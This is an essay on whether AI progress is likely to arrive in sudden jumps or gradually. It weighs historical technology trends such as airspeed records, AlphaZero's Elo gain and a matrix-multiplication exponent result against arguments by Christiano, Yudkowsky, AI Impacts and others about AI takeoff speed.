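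The jump was so large because an aircraft's speed didn't count toward the Atlantic record until it could fly about 1,600 miles. Grace points out that the Wright Flyer's top speed of about 30 mph roughly matched the record average for ocean liners in 1909. If the Flyer had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Instead, aircraft improved for 16 years without affecting the record, and then all that progress showed up in it at once.

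Intercontinental missiles repeated the pattern in 1957, with a jump of about 500 years' worth of progress. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first to cross was therefore bound to be far faster than any aircraft. Grace notes that someone following the speeds of both rockets and aircraft could have predicted this jump.

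AI could have similar thresholds. In a 2021 discussion with Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations well "economically almost worthless". Steady technical progress might have little economic effect until cars could handle the last 1%, and then a very large one. Whether progress appeared to jump would depend on whether it was measured by driving ability or revenue.

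### The case for expecting gradual progress

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, first published in 2018, AI Impacts uses the history of technology to assess how likely a sudden jump in progress is around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It starts from an "extremely low base rate" of jumps and then considers why AGI might be an exception. One argument is that once developers have built one such system, they can quickly run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replies that the same is true of all software, and that each copy usually replaces a program that is only slightly worse. It finds none of the arguments for a jump convincing, though it considers the question open.

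Calling the rate of such jumps "extremely low" now looks too strong. According to the page, AI Impacts had verified around five jumps of more than ten years, but the full investigation later found 63 events that caused jumps of that size. The rate is still low for predicting whether a jump will come at one particular point, such as when AI reaches human level.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, reaches a similar view through a different argument. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build it first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the world. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year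 period before it first doubles within a single year. Alexander cites Grace's examples in support of this view, but reports that Christiano still sees about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by looking at 50 technologies that he considered roughly randomly chosen. His *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) puts the chance that a technology ever has a big jump at between 8% and 24%. For technologies that do have one, he estimates a chance of about 1% a year. Multiplying the two upper figures gives about a 2% chance of a big jump in any given decade. This is only a starting point, and it is based on Sempere's verbal judgements about each technology's history, not on measurements against a trend.

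### Does anyone cite airspeed itself?

Airspeed barely features in the debate over how abruptly AI could advance. AI Impacts' page on AGI mentions "somewhat faster aeroplanes" in a footnote, alongside rocket cars and high-temperature superconductors, as a technology that jumped without being very important. The footnote supports the narrow point that important technologies don't seem to start with especially large jumps.

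In his table of technologies, reproduced in the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, Sempere credits aviation with a big jump but attributes it to the Wright brothers' work. Under the internal combustion engine he wrote "Probably not. If so, jet engines." That fits the speed record, where the first jet was only about four years ahead of trend. Christiano lists aeroplanes among the technologies he expects AI to resemble, but he means the industry as a whole. Nobody in these exchanges relies on the 1956 record.

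### Are the examples cherry-picked?

Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs can always find industries that have them. Christiano replied that he and others had looked at every example they could find, and asked for a case other than nuclear weapons with the kind of abrupt impact Yudkowsky expects from AI. Yudkowsky offered the Wright Flyer. Christiano answered that it had to improve a lot before it mattered, and that by then aviation was becoming an industry.

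AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its selection was biased in the opposite direction. Yudkowsky's complaint therefore doesn't fit its collection well, but it still applies to the choice of metric. Someone could make aviation look smooth by citing official airspeeds before 1956, or abrupt by citing the Atlantic crossing.

### Are old technologies relevant at all?

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, raised a deeper objection in a follow-up discussion between Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, arguing that we can learn almost nothing about intelligence from the history of other machines. He imagined someone in 1800 learning that a totally new kind of bomb would one day destroy cities. To estimate its power, that person would need to reason about physics, and the history of boat and building sizes would be "a negligible input". He compared relying on general base rates to entering a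 bookshop and worrying that it won't have your book because most shops don't sell books.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that past cases are less useful when a technology depends on entirely new physics, but he saw nothing comparable in AI. He would start from about a 5% chance of an extreme jump and change that estimate only for a specific reason. In the comments, he accepted Sempere's 24% as a reasonable chance of a jump over a technology's whole history, but put the chance of the specific jump under debate at well below 5%.

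Richard Ngo, another participant, thought we could also learn from history about the people who develop technology. It might show that great leaps of insight are rare, or that people usually overestimate how different a new technology will be. Bensinger thought such lessons would add very little to even rough reasoning about how the technology works.

The Delta 2 gives Bensinger some support, since engineers in 1955 could foresee jets much faster than the official trend implied. But they had already seen rocket aircraft fly that fast. Nobody has a comparable test of AI far beyond human level, so reasoning about how it would work is much less reliable.

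In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that AI could advance abruptly, comparing AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction. If each splitting atom causes an average of 0.999 further splits, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing, so a tiny change in the design makes a vast difference to the result. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come well before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees that the mediocre version will come first, but thinks the gap might be only a month, or even an hour. The airspeed record can't settle this disagreement, because faster aircraft didn't design their successors.

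### Do jumps happen in things that matter?

Some of the metrics AI Impacts studied are far from anything most people care about. AI Impacts sorted its metrics partly by how closely they track the purpose of a technology. The 16 trends it called "product features", such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the six that were closer to measuring a product's overall performance averaged 0.3. Six trends is a small sample, but the difference suggests that jumps are less common in what people are really trying to improve.

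The size of a jump can depend heavily on the metric. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in their cost-effectiveness.

AI Impacts uses a hypothetical gun to explain how investment can cause a technical jump and also cancel most of its economic effect. The gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second, so manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, while the value buyers got for their money rose only a little. But the argument is theoretical, and it assumes that investors recognize the threshold in advance.

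### Does heavy investment prevent jumps?

Christiano thinks that jumps become rarer as a field attracts more money and people, because they will already have found the easy improvements. He applies this to AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned Go by playing against itself. By his estimate, Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012:

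3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11 years

After allowing for extra computing power and flaws in the ratings, Christiano estimated the jump at about ten years of progress. That is right at AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate jump, so AI has arguably had one already. Christiano attributes it to a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had previously led. He doesn't expect the same in an industry that already spends heavily.

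Yudkowsky doubts that money smooths progress so reliably. He argues that research teams often stop benefiting from more people after about 50, and that a breakthrough doesn't always have a slightly worse predecessor.

Airspeed is hard to reconcile with Christiano's view, because the official record jumped in the 1950s even though governments were spending heavily on fast military aircraft. But few of those governments were trying to break the record itself, and their rocket aircraft had already flown faster.

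### A fast takeoff without a jump

Airspeed may be more useful as an example of a change in growth rate. Grace counted 20 trends with a jump and 15 with a relatively sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 trends, at least one such change, whether a speedup or a slowdown, coincided with a jump. If the pattern is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress may follow.

Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The method may also create part of the link, because one very high record can both count as a jump and steepen the trend measured through it, as the Delta 2's record did.

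AI could also speed up dramatically without any jump. Christiano gives a rough scenario in which AI's output doubles once a year until AI takes over most of the work of improving itself. The next doubling then takes six months, and the one after that takes three. If the time kept halving, the first five doublings after the takeover would fit within a year and multiply output by 32. But each doubling equals one year of progress at the old rate, so none could be more than a year ahead of the trend that preceded it. No part of the takeoff would meet AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity.

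Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023) compares this kind of progress to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but not safe to ski down. The researcher Tom Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Society would have little time to adapt to such a change, even if it were continuous.

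### Jumps and faster growth in recent AI

The two AI trends in AI Impacts' study, image recognition and chess, had no jump of ten years or more. The image recognition result is weak because the group had only two years of competition data to judge AlexNet by, the neural network that made a famous advance in 2012. The chess data are better. They run from 1984 to 2018, and Grace describes them as so smooth that a point four years ahead of trend stands out.

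More recent measures suggest faster growth. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that AI can complete half the time. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (2025) found that the top score had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Both findings describe a change in growth rate rather than a jump.

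A ten-year jump would be almost impossible on METR's measure. At one doubling every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or a 145,000-fold increase. AI would have to go in one step from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take about 70 working years. A one-year jump would more than triple the length of the tasks. That could matter a great deal, but AI Impacts wouldn't report it.

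### A worked example: matrix multiplication

AI recently caused a jump in a long-running mathematical record. The record concerns multiplying two grids of numbers, called matrices, which is a basic operation in computing. For grids with n rows and n columns, the number of arithmetic steps grows roughly as n raised to some exponent, which mathematicians have spent decades trying to lower. The ordinary method has an exponent of 3. Volker Strassen lowered it to 2.807 in 1969, and Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached 2.3755 in 1990. By 2024 it had fallen only slightly further, to 2.3713.

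In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, as Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Outside researchers have since re-proved the result. The size of this jump depends enormously on where the earlier trend starts:

| Trend starts from | Average fall per year, to 2024 | Progress in 2026, at that rate | Jump, after subtracting 2.5 years |
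|---|---|---|---|
| 1969, Strassen | 0.0079 | 15 years | 13 years |
| 1990, Coppersmith and Winograd | 0.00012 | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |

Either way, the result is a jump of more than ten years. The later start better reflects what a mathematician would have expected in 2026, after more than three decades of tiny improvements. But progress since 1990 was so slow that, measured at that rate, almost any real advance looks like centuries of work. Calling the result "a thousand years of progress" would therefore be arithmetically correct but misleading.

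The exponent also measures something AI achieved, not how capable AI is. AI may have improved steadily until it could solve this problem, just as aircraft improved steadily until they could cross the Atlantic. Maier reports that in November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can have an exponent below 9/4, so this record, unlike the Delta 2's, can't lead to a period of faster gains.
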